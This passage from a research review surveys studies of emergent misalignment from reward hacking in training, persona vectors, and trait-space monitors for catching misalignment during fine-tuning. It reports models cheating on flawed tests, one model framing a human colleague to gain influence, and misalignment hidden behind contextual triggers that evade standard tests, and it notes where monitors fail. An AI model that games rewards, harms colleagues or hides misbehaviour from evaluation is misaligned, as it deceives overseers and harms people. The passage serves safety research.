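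Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. Over 24 training steps, misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. *Inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, kept misalignment close to the level in those runs.

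Other models responded differently. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. Most runs learned to cheat, but misalignment was inconsistent. In one test, a model could gain influence by framing a human colleague for misconduct. After training on documents about reward hacking and then on the programming tasks, the smallest model framed the colleague in 65 per cent of trials with one seed and 39 per cent with another.

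Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a more varied set of programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Both models learned to cheat often but showed almost no broad misalignment. Training directly on bad examples could make both broadly misaligned, so they were not immune to it. The start of reward hacking is therefore a reason to test for broader misalignment, but doesn't reliably predict it.

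Yudelson and Ivanov's study also comes close to applying the definition of goal-like structure to large language models. Models with a general drive for reward should look for it wherever it is available. These models exploited tasks that resembled their training but often missed opportunities in unfamiliar ones. In a maze task, for instance, they could have found and exploited the file that calculated the reward, but they seldom looked for it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models probably learned a collection of tricks instead of a general drive. However, a model that pursues reward but explores poorly would fail in some of the same ways.

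### Does the route change the result?

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternative outcomes by training one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss, and the apparent differences shrank as the researchers tested more answers. This suggests that path dependence is low. But every run used the same starting model and data, so the experiment covered only a small part of what could vary.

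Rao and colleagues tested for hysteresis by training a model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The good advice seemed to protect the model from the second round of bad advice, but most of this protection disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths of the good answers, which had been much longer, and the bad ones. Wang and colleagues found that 35 steps of training on secure code almost completely removed misalignment from a version of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. Emergent misalignment of this kind seems easy to reverse, so its appearance doesn't mean the model has committed to it.

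An experiment by Jose and Stastny suggests the opposite. They trained models on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The models then spoke favourably of it, even when challenged. After reinforcement learning, however, their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

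Earlier training therefore changed the effect of later training, and the models' stated views did not predict how. Part of the difference may have existed before reinforcement learning began, because the documents had already raised misalignment on one test. The experiment also varied what the models learned, so it doesn't show that order matters when the training content is the same.

### Persona vectors and trait monitors

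Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 as a way to track and limit changes in character. To find the vector for a trait such as evil, researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then to show its opposite. They discard incoherent answers and those that don't fit the prompt, and average the model's internal activations over each remaining set. The vector is

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation with its opposite).

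Adding a multiple of a trait's vector v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Projecting the activations onto v shows how far training has moved the model in that direction. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that such vectors can be used to predict and control the character changes caused by narrow training. According to the paper, these changes occur because moving along an existing character direction lowers the loss more efficiently than learning the narrow behaviour alone. Researchers have used the vectors to counteract such changes during and after training. *VSPO* (2026) builds steering along these vectors into reinforcement learning.

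The directions form very early. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for four traits from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining, the long initial phase in which a model learns to predict text. Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but unrelated directions in such a large space would have a similarity close to zero. An evil direction is therefore not alarming in itself, and a monitor has to measure how far the model moves along it.

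Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A predictor calibrated on four other training sets converted these seven numbers into an expected rate of misaligned answers, with an alarm threshold of 6 per cent.

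The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs on three new training sets.

| Input to the predictor | Dangerous checkpoints missed, out of 217 | False alarms, out of 251 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 5 |
| One persona vector for evil | 8 | 64 |
| Training loss | 102 | 40 |

This is strong evidence that the seven traits together contain information about misalignment. But the monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before behaviour crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. The average lead time was 0.4 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore present it as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests.

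The monitor also depended heavily on its calibration. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Recalibration reduced the share missed to 16 per cent. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start, and recalibration didn't make it reliable for them. When the calibration data lacked the main sets of harmful examples, it missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. It is therefore much better at detecting kinds of misalignment represented in its calibration data than new ones.

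### What stands in the way

**There is no agreed order parameter for a goal.** In the clustering example, the order parameter was a prototype's position. For the mouse, it could be how often it goes to the cheese minus how often it goes to the corner, measured on grids where it must choose. This works because the experimenter already knows both goals. A persona vector measures a trait, which may accompany many different goals. The local learning coefficient measures complexity but doesn't show which goal the behaviour serves.

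Wang and colleagues offer a partial way around this. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became on the fine-tuning data, without a misalignment test. The toxic persona and three related features were in the top 100. People could inspect such a list for unexpected changes, but the researchers still needed a misalignment test to show which features affected behaviour.

Researchers must choose test examples before they know which goal the network has learned. In the second phase of the cheese experiment, a mouse seeking the corner would still find the cheese in the about 29 per cent of random layouts where the cheese lies on a route to the corner. Only the other layouts distinguish the two goals, and to choose them, researchers must already suspect that the mouse is seeking the corner.

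The choice of questions also affects how serious a problem appears. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 20 per cent on their best-known eight questions, which they selected after seeing the results, but only 6 per cent on the 48 questions they chose in advance. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may pass a standard test and still misbehave when the trigger appears.

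Researchers can reduce the risk by varying situations systematically and keeping some tests out of development. Detecting rare behaviour also takes many trials. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 answers, researchers need about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Internal measurements on neutral prompts need fewer samples, but Nghiem and colleagues have not tested their monitor on hidden triggers or on models that recognise when they are being evaluated.

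In reinforcement learning, the training data change when the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) changes. A measurement on recent training data can therefore change even if the network's response to any given situation doesn't. Testing every checkpoint on the same fixed set of situations removes this ambiguity.

To estimate regret, Elliott and colleagues weight each past episode by its probability under the policy being evaluated, divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the action probabilities. But the weights can become extreme. An episode of ten actions, each with probability 0.5 under the old policy and 0.9 under the new one, gets a weight of about 357. The method also can't evaluate actions that the old policy never took.

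When a network changes gradually, without a loss of stability, there is no reason to expect critical slowing down. A steady drift may be easier to extrapolate than a jump, and developers can set an alarm at a chosen level, such as an unacceptable rate of harmful answers. Reaching that level matters in practice, but it doesn't show that training has settled on one strategy.

**Developers can do few training runs at full scale.** Smaller models are an uncertain substitute. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from training on insecure code only in very large models, although other training data can misalign much smaller ones. A more promising option is to repeat only the later stages of training, starting several fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning runs from one pretrained model. This costs a small fraction of what it would cost to train that model again. Repeating only the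 later stages wouldn't help with goals that form during pretraining.

### What a usable monitor would record

A practical monitor could take low-compute measurements often and compute-heavy ones only after an alarm. The following design is an inference from the evidence above, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| What to record | What sets off the alarm | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model exploits the scoring during training | A sustained rise above the rate in environments without known flaws | Repair the environments and run the misalignment tests |
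| Trait projections on fixed neutral prompts | A predicted misalignment rate above the calibrated threshold | Save the checkpoint and run the full behavioural tests |
| Outcomes in situations that separate the intended goal from named alternatives | The unintended outcome becomes more common in two consecutive tests | Pause training and start forked runs from this checkpoint and earlier ones |
| Final behaviour of the forked runs, some with corrected data | The unintended outcome persists despite the correction | Return to an earlier checkpoint from which the correction still works |

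At the error rates that Nghiem and colleagues measured, only about a third of trait alarms would be correct if 1 per cent of checkpoints were dangerous, so an alarm alone does not justify stopping a run. Running the behavioural tests is a proportionate response, and the results would also show whether the monitor needs recalibrating. If the model or training method changes, the monitor should be recalibrated before the run begins.

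Developers should set the thresholds using blocked runs like Howe's and harmless training that changes the model substantially. In one comparison by Nghiem and colleagues, a model trained on safe sports advice moved 72 per cent as far as the same model trained on dangerous advice, but did not become misaligned.

The log should also contain everything needed to fork a run, including the weights, the optimiser state, the order of the data and the state of the random number generator. For reinforcement learning, it should also record the probability of each action under the policy that took it. The local learning coefficient is worth estimating at saved checkpoints, but it shouldn't trigger any intervention without a tested threshold.

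Forked runs are the only entry in the table that tests commitment directly. The date they give applies only to the correction the developers tried, so the log should record what that correction was and how long it lasted.
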